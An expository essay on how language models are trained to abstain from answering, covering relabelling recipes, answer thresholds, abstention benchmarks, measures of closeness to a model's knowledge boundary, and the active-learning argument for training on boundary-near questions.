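# Choosing Training Examples for Abstention: Clear-Cut Questions or Questions near the Knowledge Boundary

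## How models are trained to say "I don't know"

A language model abstains when it declines to answer a question, usually by saying "I don't know" or something similar. Developers want models to do this because otherwise they often hallucinate, which means they make fluent, plausible statements that are false.

Prompting a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer is not enough. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. They give a statistical explanation of how such errors start in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which fits the model to text. A birthday follows no pattern the model could use to work it out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly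 once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Developers can try to address this through fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on chosen examples. They show the model questions with the replies it should give, some of which can be "I don't know". It is hard to decide which questions to include and which of them should get that reply. A ready-made list won't work, because a question one model can't answer may be easy for another.

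### The relabelling recipe

The standard procedure lets the model's own performance decide:

1. Take a set of questions with reference answers, trivia for instance.
2. Have the model answer each question, once or several times.
3. Grade its answers against the reference.
4. If the model did well enough on a question, keep a correct answer as the training target. If it did not, put "I don't know" where the reference answer stood. This replacement is relabelling.
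5. Fine-tune the model on the result.

Most of what follows depends on what counts as "well enough" in step 4. The share of sampled answers that are correct is an estimate of the success rate, p, the probability that a given model answers a given question correctly. The two 2023 papers that established the recipe estimated p differently and set different thresholds for it.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) took one model answer per question and sorted the questions into "certain" if the answer matched the reference and "uncertain" if it didn't. Their main method kept the reference answer for every question and appended "I am sure" or "I am unsure" accordingly, so it is not quite relabelling. A variant in their appendix, R-Tuning-R, does relabel, replacing the answers to uncertain questions with one of 16 stock phrases such as "It is impossible to know." They preferred the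 appended version because replacement discards correct answers that the model could have learned from, and because a model trained to either answer or decline cannot give an answer while expressing uncertainty about it.

The variant did raise accuracy on the questions the model answered. After relabelling, LLaMA-13B (a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta) answered 44% of ParaRel, a test set of short factual questions, and got 87% of those right. After ordinary fine-tuning on every reference answer, the same model answered every question and got 67% right. Comparing these percentages overstates the benefit of relabelling, because the 87% covers only the questions the model answered. Out of every 100 questions, the relabelled model answered about 38 correctly and the ordinary one about 67. Even if the ordinary model was right on all 44 questions that the relabelled one attempted, it must also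 have been right on at least 22 of the 56 that the relabelled one declined.

This is arguably an unfair standard for what the model "could have answered", because ordinary fine-tuning taught the model things. The loss is smaller when measured against the model before any fine-tuning. The relabelled model declined about one in six of the questions that the original got right. The recipe did worse on multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA answered fewer than 10% of them after relabelling, and got under half of those right.

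In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers from a model to each of 8,000 questions in the TriviaQA dataset. They called the fraction of correct answers, p, the "expected accuracy". In their simplest method, Absolute, a question counted as known if at least one of the ten answers was correct (an expected accuracy of at least 0.1). The training target for a known question was a correct answer that the model itself had given. For the other questions, it was a fixed apology for not being able to answer.

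The Multisample method set no cutoff between known and unknown questions. It put all ten sampled answers to each question in the training set, keeping the correct ones and replacing each wrong one with a refusal. A question the model got right seven times therefore appeared ten times, with seven correct answers and three refusals.

Two scores compare each trained model with its predecessor. The over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the old model answered correctly that the new model declines to answer. The prudence score is the share of questions neither model answers correctly that the new model declines instead of answering wrongly. With LLaMA2-Chat-13B on TriviaQA, Absolute reached 48% prudence at 10% over-conservativeness. Multisample reached 68% and 16%, so it produced more wanted and unwanted refusals. Only telling the model in the prompt that it may decline gave 34%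 and 12.5%, both worse than Absolute.

As a control, Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same 8,000 questions without relabeling, using the reference answer wherever Absolute would have used a refusal. On a separate set of 1,000 questions that the original model had answered without error, accuracy fell to 88% with the control and 96% with Absolute. Yang and colleagues suspect that training a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge teaches it to make things up, including on questions it could have answered correctly.

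### When answering pays

A threshold of 0.1 may look arbitrary, and whether it is sensible depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer earns −τ, and abstaining earns 0, for some number τ between 0 and 1. A model that answers a question with success rate p can expect

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ.

This is positive exactly when p exceeds τ, so τ is the answer threshold, the success rate above which answering is better than abstaining. The penalty for a wrong answer is τ/(1 − τ) times the reward for a right one. This ratio is 1 at τ = 0.5, 9 at τ = 0.9, and 1/9 at τ = 0.1. By that measure, Yang and colleagues' cutoff suits settings where a wrong answer does little harm, such as a pub quiz, better than settings where it could do serious harm, such as a pharmacy.

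C. K. Chow derived this rule for character-recognition machines in papers published in 1957 and 1970. Such a machine can reject a smudged character instead of guessing, and Chow showed that it should do so whenever the probability that its best guess is correct is below a threshold. He set the penalty at 0 for a correct reading, 1 for an error and a smaller amount for a rejection. Subtracting 1 − τ from each of the payoffs above gives the same scheme, with a penalty of 1 − τ for a rejection. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff doesn't change which choice is best, so the two rules are equivalent.

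Kalai and colleagues use a third scaling, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the threshold. This is the payoff above divided by 1 − τ, with t in place of τ. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. The paper mistakenly prints 2 as the penalty at 0.75.

Kalai and colleagues use the rule mainly to criticize benchmarks. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, which amounts to setting τ at zero, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. A developer who trains a model to abstain will therefore see the model's scores drop on nearly all the tests people use to compare models, and any later tuning towards those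 tests pushes the model back to guessing.

One proposal is to state the confidence threshold in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and to give the penalty for mistakes as the reason. A single model could then do well at every threshold. Without a stated threshold, no single model is best at all of them unless it is always right. The usual relabelled training set doesn't state one, so whoever builds it picks a threshold τ, knowingly or not, and the fine-tuned model keeps that threshold in every later use.

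It follows that the knowledge boundary, the dividing line between questions a model can answer reliably enough and those it cannot, is only partly a fact about the model. It lies where p equals τ. A question with a success rate of 0.5 is inside the boundary if errors are cheap and outside it if they are dear, with no change to the model at all. (Success rate is also just one of several ways to judge how close a question lies to the boundary.)

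### Measuring abstention

Four quantities recur in the literature, under various names. Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Over-refusal is abstaining on questions the model could have answered correctly. Calibration is how closely the confidence a model states or implies matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence should be correct.

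The table shows invented results for three versions of one model on 100 questions. Version A always answers and gets 60 right. Versions B and C learned to abstain, and C does so much more readily. Over-refusal, measured separately for B and C, is the share of the 60 questions A gets right on which that version abstains.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 60 / 40 / 0 | 56 / 14 / 30 | 38 / 2 / 60 |
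| Coverage | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Selective risk | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Over-refusal | 0% | 7% | 37% |
| Average stated confidence in answers | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Total payoff at τ = 0.1 | 50 | 49 | 34 |
| Total payoff at τ = 0.5 | 10 | 21 | 18 |
| Total payoff at τ = 0.9 | −30 | −7 | 2 |

On calibration, A is overconfident by 30 points, since it states 90% and is right 60% of the time. B is overconfident by 5 points and C is underconfident by 10. (A proper test makes this comparison separately at each level of confidence, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average.)

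Each version is best at one of the three thresholds. C has by far the lowest selective risk, but it is a poor choice unless errors are very harmful, because it withholds more than a third of the correct answers A would have given. C can look like the best version in a paper that reports accuracy on answered questions but not coverage.

### How well current models abstain

Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The headline score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and refusals count as zero. This is the payoff rule at τ = 0.5 with every payoff doubled. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 score 48 and 46.

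This is a large rise in a year. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Easier questions do not explain the rise, since Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones in October 2026 lowered scores by 2 points on average.

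The two top-scoring models behave quite differently. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly, so its score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong and declines or only partly answers the remaining 10%. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two-thirds of the time, compared with only 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Given that rate, Carbon's score of 54 implies that it gets roughly 59% right and 5% wrong, and declines or partly answers over a third. Fable 5.1 therefore gives more correct answers, while Carbon is much better at abstaining. Carbon scores higher at τ = 0.5, but if partial answers count as abstentions, Fable 5.1 scores higher when τ is below about 0.35.

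Newer models have since raised the accuracy record. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on the benchmark's accuracy measure. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model abstains well, because a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. The share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly is also inadequate on its own. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest such share, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably could answer few questions correctly and declined nearly all the others.

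All of this concerns questions that have an answer, whether or not the model knows it. Other questions call for abstention whatever the model knows, because they rest on a false premise, leave out essential information or ask about something nobody has found out. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled 20 datasets of such questions and tested 20 models on them. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training targets.

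Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 24% may not apply to current ones. The finding fits what Kalai and colleagues say about grading, if the reasoning training rewarded right answers and gave nothing for a refusal. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but then fail to decline it. If that holds more widely, part of abstention training is connecting a signal the model already has to the words "I don't know".

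### Which questions to train on

Benchmark scores do not reveal which training examples produced the behaviour, so the choice of examples needs evidence of its own. Take three questions and an imaginary mid-sized model, with made-up success rates:

- On what date was Adam Kalai born? (p = 0.02)
- Which town hosted the 1956 Winter Olympics? (p = 0.5)
- What is the capital of France? (p = 0.98)

The birthday and capital questions are clear-cut examples, which are training questions the model almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right. When τ is 0.5, the Olympics question is a boundary-near example, which is one whose success rate is close to the answer threshold.

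The 2023 methods give mostly the same labels to the two clear-cut questions. With a single sampled answer, as in R-Tuning, the birthday question is labeled with a refusal 98% of the time, and the capital question keeps its answer just as often. With ten samples and a threshold of 0.1, the birthday question has an 18% chance of getting at least one correct answer by luck, which would be enough to count it as known.

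The methods label the Olympics question differently. Labeling from a single sample is equally likely to mark it known or unknown. Absolute will almost certainly mark it known and train the model to answer, while Multisample will include it about five times with an answer and five times with a refusal. A developer could also leave the question out. The payoff rule doesn't determine its label, because answering and abstaining have the same expected payoff at p = τ.

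A developer might still want to include the Olympics question in the training set. The model presumably needs little training on the question about Paris, and if the set contains only capitals and obscure birthdays, the model has to work out for itself where in the wide gap between them to stop answering. But the Olympics question is also the one the developer is least sure how to label. The developer therefore has to decide whether to train on the birthday and the capital, the Olympics question, or all three.

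## Ways to measure how close a question is to the knowledge boundary

The success rates above for Kalai's birthday, the 1956 Olympics and the capital of France were invented. For a real model, a developer has to estimate how close each question is to the boundary. The developer can check whether the model's answers are right, check whether they agree with one another, or use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. These measures mostly agree on easy questions, but some questions are far outside the boundary by one measure and well inside it by another.

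### Success rate

The most direct measure is the success rate, p. As in the relabelling recipe, a developer samples N answers and estimates p as the share that are correct. The question's distance from the boundary is then |p − τ|. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers per question and count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. For multiple-choice questions, a developer can skip the sampling and use the probability that the model assigns to the correct option.

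Ten answers give only a rough estimate of p. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is 0.16 for a question with p = 0.5. For about one such question in nine, either two or fewer answers or eight or more will be correct, so the question will look much more clear-cut than it is. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. The error is largest at p = 0.5, so when τ is near 0.5, the estimate is least precise for the questions closest to the boundary.

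### Response certainty

Response certainty is how much a model's repeated answers to the same question agree, whether or not they are right. A developer can compute it for questions that have no reference answer.

For multiple-choice questions, the usual measure is the entropy over the options:

H = −Σ P(o) log P(o)

Here P(o) is the probability the model gives to option o. H is 0 when one option has all the probability, and it is log 4 (about 1.39) when four options share it equally. Zhu and colleagues use negative entropy, so that a higher number means more certainty, but the formula they print is for plain entropy.

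For free-form answers, they convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of different samples:

C = (1 / (N(N − 1))) Σ cos(E(aⱼ), E(aₖ)), summed over all j ≠ k

C is 1 if all the answers are identical. But contradictory answers can have similar embeddings. For example, the embeddings of "1956" and "1960" are probably close, although at most one of these answers can be right.

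Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*, handles this better. It takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group together the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong in one group if each entails the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question asks for the capital of France.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c.

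In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of the sampled answers that fall in the group. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well semantic entropy picks out wrong answers. The test used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, and entropy over the exact wording averaged 0.69.

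Certainty does not translate directly into a distance from the boundary, because it can differ between questions with the same success rate. Suppose five of ten answers are right, a success rate of 0.5. Semantic entropy is 0.69 if the other five all give the same wrong answer, but 1.5 if they give five different wrong answers.

### Distance from a probe's dividing plane

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, here to predict whether the model will answer correctly. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, trained one on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, which they had labeled by whether the model answered them correctly. If x is the list of activations for a question, the probe's estimate is

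P(correct) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The points where w·x + b = 0 form a plane (strictly a hyperplane, since x has thousands of dimensions) on which the estimate is exactly 50%. A question's distance from it is

d = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The sign of w·x + b shows which side the question is on, and it is positive where the probe predicts a correct answer. An and colleagues take the activations either at the end of the question, before the model has produced anything, or at the end of its answer.

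When they sorted questions into ten groups by distance from the plane, the probe's AUROC in the nearest group was below 0.6. They take this as a sign of noisy labels near the plane. But even with perfect labels, a good probe would do badly there, because it would give all those questions a probability of about 50%, which leaves little to rank them by.

The probe's plane, w·x + b = 0, corresponds to a threshold of τ = 0.5. For another threshold, the boundary is the parallel plane where w·x + b = log(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 at τ = 0.9. This works only if the probe's probabilities are well calibrated.

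### The SliCK categories

The measures so far usually come from a single prompt. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) also varied the prompt in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked each question with ten different prompts, each starting with four solved examples of the same kind of question. With each prompt, they took one greedy answer, where the model picks the most probable token (word or word-piece) at every step, and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens.

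That makes 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. The table below defines the four categories of their scheme, SliCK, using G, the share of greedy answers that are correct, and S, the share of sampled answers that are correct. The last column shows how often each category occurred when they tested Google's PaLM 2-S on EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from Wikidata facts.

| Category | Definition | Share of questions |
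|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | G = 1 | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | 0 < G < 1 | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | G = 0 and S > 0 | 17% |
| Unknown | G = 0 and S = 0 | 36% |

The Unknown label was reliable. After fine-tuning on other questions, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. Labels were less reliable when they were based on fewer than ten prompts or on asking the model whether the reference answer was true.

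The categories don't consistently match success rates. A question can be WeaklyKnown even though 40% of the sampled answers are correct, if a wrong answer is always slightly more probable than the right one, while a question with one correct greedy answer and 10% correct samples is MaybeKnown. MaybeKnown also covers questions with one to nine correct greedy answers out of ten, so it includes many that are not close to any particular τ.

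### Four hard cases

Four questions show where the measures disagree. The behaviour described here is assumed, though the last two questions come from published examples.

- **A misconception.** What colour is a polar bear's skin? (It is black, but the model always says white.)
- **A lucky guess.** In which month was Adam Kalai born? (The model guesses evenly among the twelve months.)
- **A formatting failure.** When did BSkyB launch its digital service? (The reference says 1998. The model's greedy answer is always 1 October 1998, and three in ten sampled answers give only the year.)
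- **A prompt-dependent answer.** What is the capital of Toledo District, in Belize? (With five of the ten prompts the model always says Punta Gorda, which is right. With the other five it always says Belmopan.)

| | Polar bear | Birth month | BSkyB | Toledo District |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (exact match) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0 or 1 with one prompt, 0.5 over ten |
| Answer similarity | 1 | Probably fairly high | Probably high | 1 with one prompt, lower over ten |
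| Semantic entropy | 0 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0 with one prompt, 0.7 over ten |
| Probe | Could be either side | Probably the "wrong" side | Depends on how the developer graded the probe's training data | May change with the prompt |
| SliCK | Unknown | MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown | WeaklyKnown | MaybeKnown |
| Better reply at τ = 0.5 | Abstain | Abstain | Answer | Depends on the prompt |

(As multiple-choice questions, they would get much the same treatment from entropy over the options as from semantic entropy.)

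The misconception matters most for choosing training examples, because the two measures classify it differently. The model never answers the polar bear question correctly, so by success rate it is as far outside the boundary as possible and counts as a clear-cut example, with the label "I don't know". By certainty, it looks the same as the question about the capital of France. A developer who selects on certainty alone would keep it as something the model knows, while one who selects on success rate would train the model to decline a question that it answers with complete consistency.

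In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what they call self-consistent errors, where the greedy answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all mean the same as it does. On four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for these. The drop follows almost directly from the definition, since answers that all agree have the lowest possible entropy.

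Probes did better, with an AUROC on self-consistent errors of 0.75 to 0.86 when training and test questions came from the same dataset and 0.69 to 0.79 when they didn't. The activations therefore contain some information about whether a consistent answer is wrong. However, these probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers, and Tan and colleagues trained them on data in which every wrong answer was self-consistent. A probe trained on an ordinary mix of errors may do worse. One trained to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, as in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), would presumably also miss self-consistent errors.

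Larger models don't seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, the number of these errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as the models grew, while other errors became much rarer. If that continues, self-consistent errors will make up a growing share of mistakes.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) helps explain why certainty fails here by dividing uncertainty about meaning into two parts. Semantic entropy is the part that remains when one takes a single model as given. The other part is doubt about whether that model is the right one, which is very hard to estimate for a large language model. Consulting a different model is a crude but useful substitute for that estimate. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent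 error. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised AUROC on self-consistent errors in every comparison by Tan and colleagues, for example from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama3.1-8B on science questions.

Zhu and colleagues combine success rate with certainty. Among the questions the model fails, they relabel only those with the least certain answers. This keeps the polar bear question from being mistaken for knowledge but also removes it from the training set, so the model gets no direct training to abstain on questions where it is most certain of a wrong answer.

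Any rule that treats a single correct answer as knowledge can also count lucky guesses. A model with a one-in-twelve chance of guessing Kalai's birth month has a 58% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Over SliCK's 160 sampled answers, it is practically certain to be right at least once, which keeps the question out of the Unknown category. Gekhman and colleagues argue that a model which sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact. This argument is more convincing for questions with thousands of possible answers than for those with a dozen. In their training data, only 5% of questions asking which country something is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of those asking where a person was born. This may be because countries are better known, but they are also easier to guess.

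The formatting failure is mainly a grading problem. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that exact matching had marked wrong and found that ten were paraphrases or differed only in how specific they were. Semantic entropy can fail here too, as in the BSkyB question, which is an example from Farquhar and colleagues. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but not vice versa, so the method puts the two answers in different groups and the model looks uncertain. Embedding similarity would probably do better on this question, for the same reason that it does worse on contradictory dates.

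Gekhman and colleagues give the Toledo District question as a real example of MaybeKnown. The assumed model gives the same answer every time it sees any one prompt, so the question looks clear-cut. Only comparing answers across prompts shows that it is near the boundary. A developer who knows what prompt the finished model will receive should measure with that prompt. Otherwise, it makes sense to average over a range of prompts.

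### What moves the boundary

Changing τ alone can reorder the questions. At τ = 0.9, the Olympics question (p = 0.5) is 0.4 from the boundary, while the question about the capital of France (p = 0.98) is only 0.08 from it. The France question is then both clear-cut and near the boundary, so the two kinds of example are clearly distinct only when τ is not extreme. The certainty measures and the SliCK categories don't involve τ.

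The number of samples matters as well, and not just for precision. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, train reasoning models to abstain, and treat a question as within the boundary if at least one of K = 16 sampled answers is correct. The probability that a question gets no correct answers, and so counts as beyond the boundary, is (1 − p)ᴷ. If that happens, the developer can be 95% confident that p is below

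1 − 0.05^(1/K)

If every sampled answer to a question is wrong, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the model's chance of answering correctly is 31% for 8 samples, 17% for 16 and 4.6% for 64. So a model that gets the question right one time in six could still fail 16 times in a row.

Huang and colleagues report that the accuracy of boundary detection on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 78% with 4 samples to 90% with 16. Under their rule, though, more samples also let harder questions count as within the boundary. A question has an even chance of counting at p = 0.16 with 4 samples, at 0.04 with 16 and at 0.01 with 64. With enough samples, any question that the model could ever get right would count. Comparing the estimated success rate with a fixed τ avoids this, since more samples then make the estimate more precise without changing the threshold.

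Decoding settings can have a similar effect. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a question has two possible one-token answers and the right one has a probability of 40% at T = 1, that probability falls to 31% at T = 0.5, and with greedy decoding the model never gives the right answer. With τ = 0.35, the question is inside the boundary at T = 1 and outside it at the other two settings. Zhu and colleagues sample at 1.0, Huang and colleagues at 0.7, and Gekhman and colleagues at 0.5. With greedy decoding and a single prompt, every success rate is 0 or 1, so no question is near the boundary unless τ is close to 0 or 1.

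Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary is an estimate that depends on the model's current state, the number of samples and the decoding settings, and that it doesn't prove the model lacks the knowledge. Their estimate also counts "I don't know" as a failure, so a question that the model could answer but declines 16 times falls beyond the boundary.

### When the prompt itself triggers abstention

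Models sometimes decline questions they can answer, and a small change to the prompt can be enough to cause this. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false, all with a definite answer. The current version of the study tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding it to four-option multiple-choice questions made little difference.

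Models chose options such as "Triangular" and "Cerulean" nearly as often as "Unknown", and in one response a model explained that "Cerulean" would serve as a placeholder for uncertainty. Their use of the extra option did depend on the problem, however. They chose "Unknown" much more often on a separate set of problems for which it was the correct answer, and more often on problems that took more steps to solve.

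Ling and colleagues then removed the "Unknown" option and asked again about the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, which is limited evidence of hidden ability because guessing gives 50%. If a model either solves a problem or guesses at random, 66% means that it solved about a third of them. At that accuracy, answering is better on average than abstaining at τ = 0.5, but worse at τ = 0.75. The models' written reasoning is stronger evidence of hidden ability. According to a separate classifier, the reasoning had reached the correct conclusion in 41% of the cases where the model then chose "Unknown".

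More sampling would not remove the effect. When the researchers ran the test three times, the models abstained every time on 66% of these problems, and raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased abstention by at most 7.4 points. At least for true-or-false questions, a developer estimating success rates should therefore use a prompt that doesn't offer abstention, because otherwise the estimate mixes what the model can answer with how readily it abstains.

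### Similar wording is a different kind of closeness

None of these measures shows whether two questions look alike. "Which town hosted the 1952 Winter Olympics?" differs by one digit from the same question about 1956, but a model might always get one right and never the other. Questions about the 1956 Olympics and the melting point of tin share almost no words, yet they are equally close to the boundary if both have a success rate of 0.5.

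Zhu and colleagues measure resemblance separately. For each relabelled question, they find the question with the most similar activations among those that kept their answers. Their conflict rate is the share of relabelled questions for which that similarity exceeds a cutoff, such as a cosine of 0.97. The two questions in a pair above the cutoff have nearly the same activations but opposite labels, and both can be clear-cut, with success rates of 0.98 and 0.02.

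## The active-learning argument for training near the boundary

The theoretical case for including the Olympics question comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples a teacher should label. The learner learns most from the labels it is least sure of. By this reasoning, the developer should skip the question about the capital of France, which the model obviously knows, and label questions that the model gets right about half the time.

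### Uncertainty sampling

The best-known form of active learning is uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale (1994) named and tested in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They wanted to sort news headlines by topic without paying people to read hundreds of thousands of them. The method is a loop:

1. Train a first classifier on a few labelled examples.
2. Use it to estimate, for every unlabelled example, the probability that the example belongs to the topic.
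3. Pick the examples whose estimates are closest to 0.5.
4. Have a person label them.
5. Retrain the classifier on everything labelled so far and return to step 2.

The test used 319,463 Associated Press headlines and ten topics, the most common of which covered only 0.5% of the headlines. Each run started with three headlines on the topic and added four labelled headlines in each of 249 rounds, for a total of 999. For most topics, the resulting classifier was about as good as, or better than, one trained on the full set. Random sampling sometimes needed 500 times as many labels to do as well.

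That figure probably overstates what uncertainty sampling can do elsewhere. On six of the ten topics, the 999 chosen headlines beat the full set, which Lewis and Gale took as a sign that their training method handled large sets badly. The topics were also so rare that 1,000 random headlines would contain about five relevant ones at most. Part of the gain therefore came from finding any relevant headlines at all, but not all of it, since picking the headlines most likely to be relevant worked less well than picking the uncertain ones. Abstention data rarely have a class this scarce. HighlyKnown and Unknown questions were both common in Gekhman and colleagues' data, so a random sample would contain plenty of each.

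### Finding a cut-off

A one-dimensional example shows where the savings come from. Suppose a developer can place questions on a scale from 0 (famous) to 1 (obscure), and the model can answer every question correctly up to a cut-off of 0.37 and none beyond it. The developer doesn't know where the cut-off is.

The efficient way to find the cut-off is to label the question at the midpoint of the remaining interval each time. The question at 0.5 is unknown and the one at 0.25 is known, so the cut-off lies between them. Five more labels, at 0.375, 0.313, 0.344, 0.359 and 0.367, narrow it to between 0.367 and 0.375, which is less than 1% of the scale. Each label halves the interval, so n labels leave an interval of width 2⁻ⁿ.

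Random labels also bracket the cut-off, between the most obscure known question and the most famous unknown one. But with n random labels this gap averages about 2/n, so shrinking it to 1% takes about 200 labels. If the midpoint of the gap only has to be within 1% of the cut-off, six chosen labels are always enough, and 100 random ones are enough about 87% of the time. MIT's course notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* give similar figures for an example of this kind, about 6 labels compared with close to 100. The difference grows with the precision required. Shrinking the gap to 0.01% takes 14 chosen labels or about 20,000 random ones.

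### Asking and declining

After seven labels, the developer still can't classify the questions between 0.367 and 0.375. An active learner would choose its next question to label from that range. A learner that must never make a mistake would classify every question outside that range and abstain on the rest.

El-Yaniv and Wiener formalized this connection in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (2012). A selective classifier can decline to classify, and it is perfect if it is never wrong when it does classify. The disagreement region is the set of questions on which the rules that fit the labels so far disagree. Here, those rules are all the cut-offs between 0.367 and 0.375. The active learner asks only about questions inside the disagreement region, and the perfect selective classifier classifies only those outside it. The best possible coverage is therefore the share of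 questions outside the region, a result restated in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015). In the example, coverage is 99.2% after seven chosen labels and averages about 98% after 100 random ones.

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that active learning can be reduced to selective classification. Under this reduction, if a perfect selective classifier's coverage rises quickly with more labeled examples, the corresponding active learner needs few labels.

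The learner in this theory declines a question because it doesn't yet know where the cut-off is, which more labels would fix. A language model should decline the question about Kalai's birthday because it doesn't know the date. Labelling that question "unknown" settles how to classify it but adds nothing to what the model knows about Kalai. The theory therefore doesn't show that the questions a model should decline are also the best ones to train it on. The proof also requires error-free labels and a candidate rule that classifies every question correctly.

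### The argument and its premises

The argument for boundary-near abstention data can be set out as follows:

1. Labels are expensive, so a developer can afford only a limited number.
2. Labels are reliable, including those near the boundary.
3. The learner already knows roughly where the boundary is.
4. A simple rule separates the questions to answer from the questions to decline.
5. Errors near the boundary are the ones that matter.

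If all five conditions hold, the developer should concentrate on questions near the boundary. The cut-off example satisfies the first four by construction and the fifth because every misplaced question counts equally, but real abstention data satisfy the conditions less well.

### What a label costs

Active learning grew out of tasks in which people supply the labels. Lewis and Gale wrote of "expensive human effort". *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialist translation can cost $5 a sentence.

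Abstention labels usually come from grading sampled answers automatically, as in the relabelling recipe and in newer methods such as *TIAR* (2026). Once a dataset has reference answers, each further label requires only sampling answers from the model. Without reference answers, someone has to judge whether the model is right, which makes labels expensive. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) proposes EliCal, a two-stage training method that uses few correctness labels to improve how models express confidence.

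Questions near the boundary need the most samples to label. Putting a question on the correct side of the threshold τ = 0.5 with 95% probability takes three samples if its success rate p is 0.9, but about 270 if p is 0.55. In general, the number grows with 1/(p − τ)². Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, study how best to sort many items into those above and below a threshold by repeated sampling. The standard active-learning argument assumes that all labels are equally easy to obtain, but here the supposedly most valuable ones take about ninety times as many samples as some of the others.

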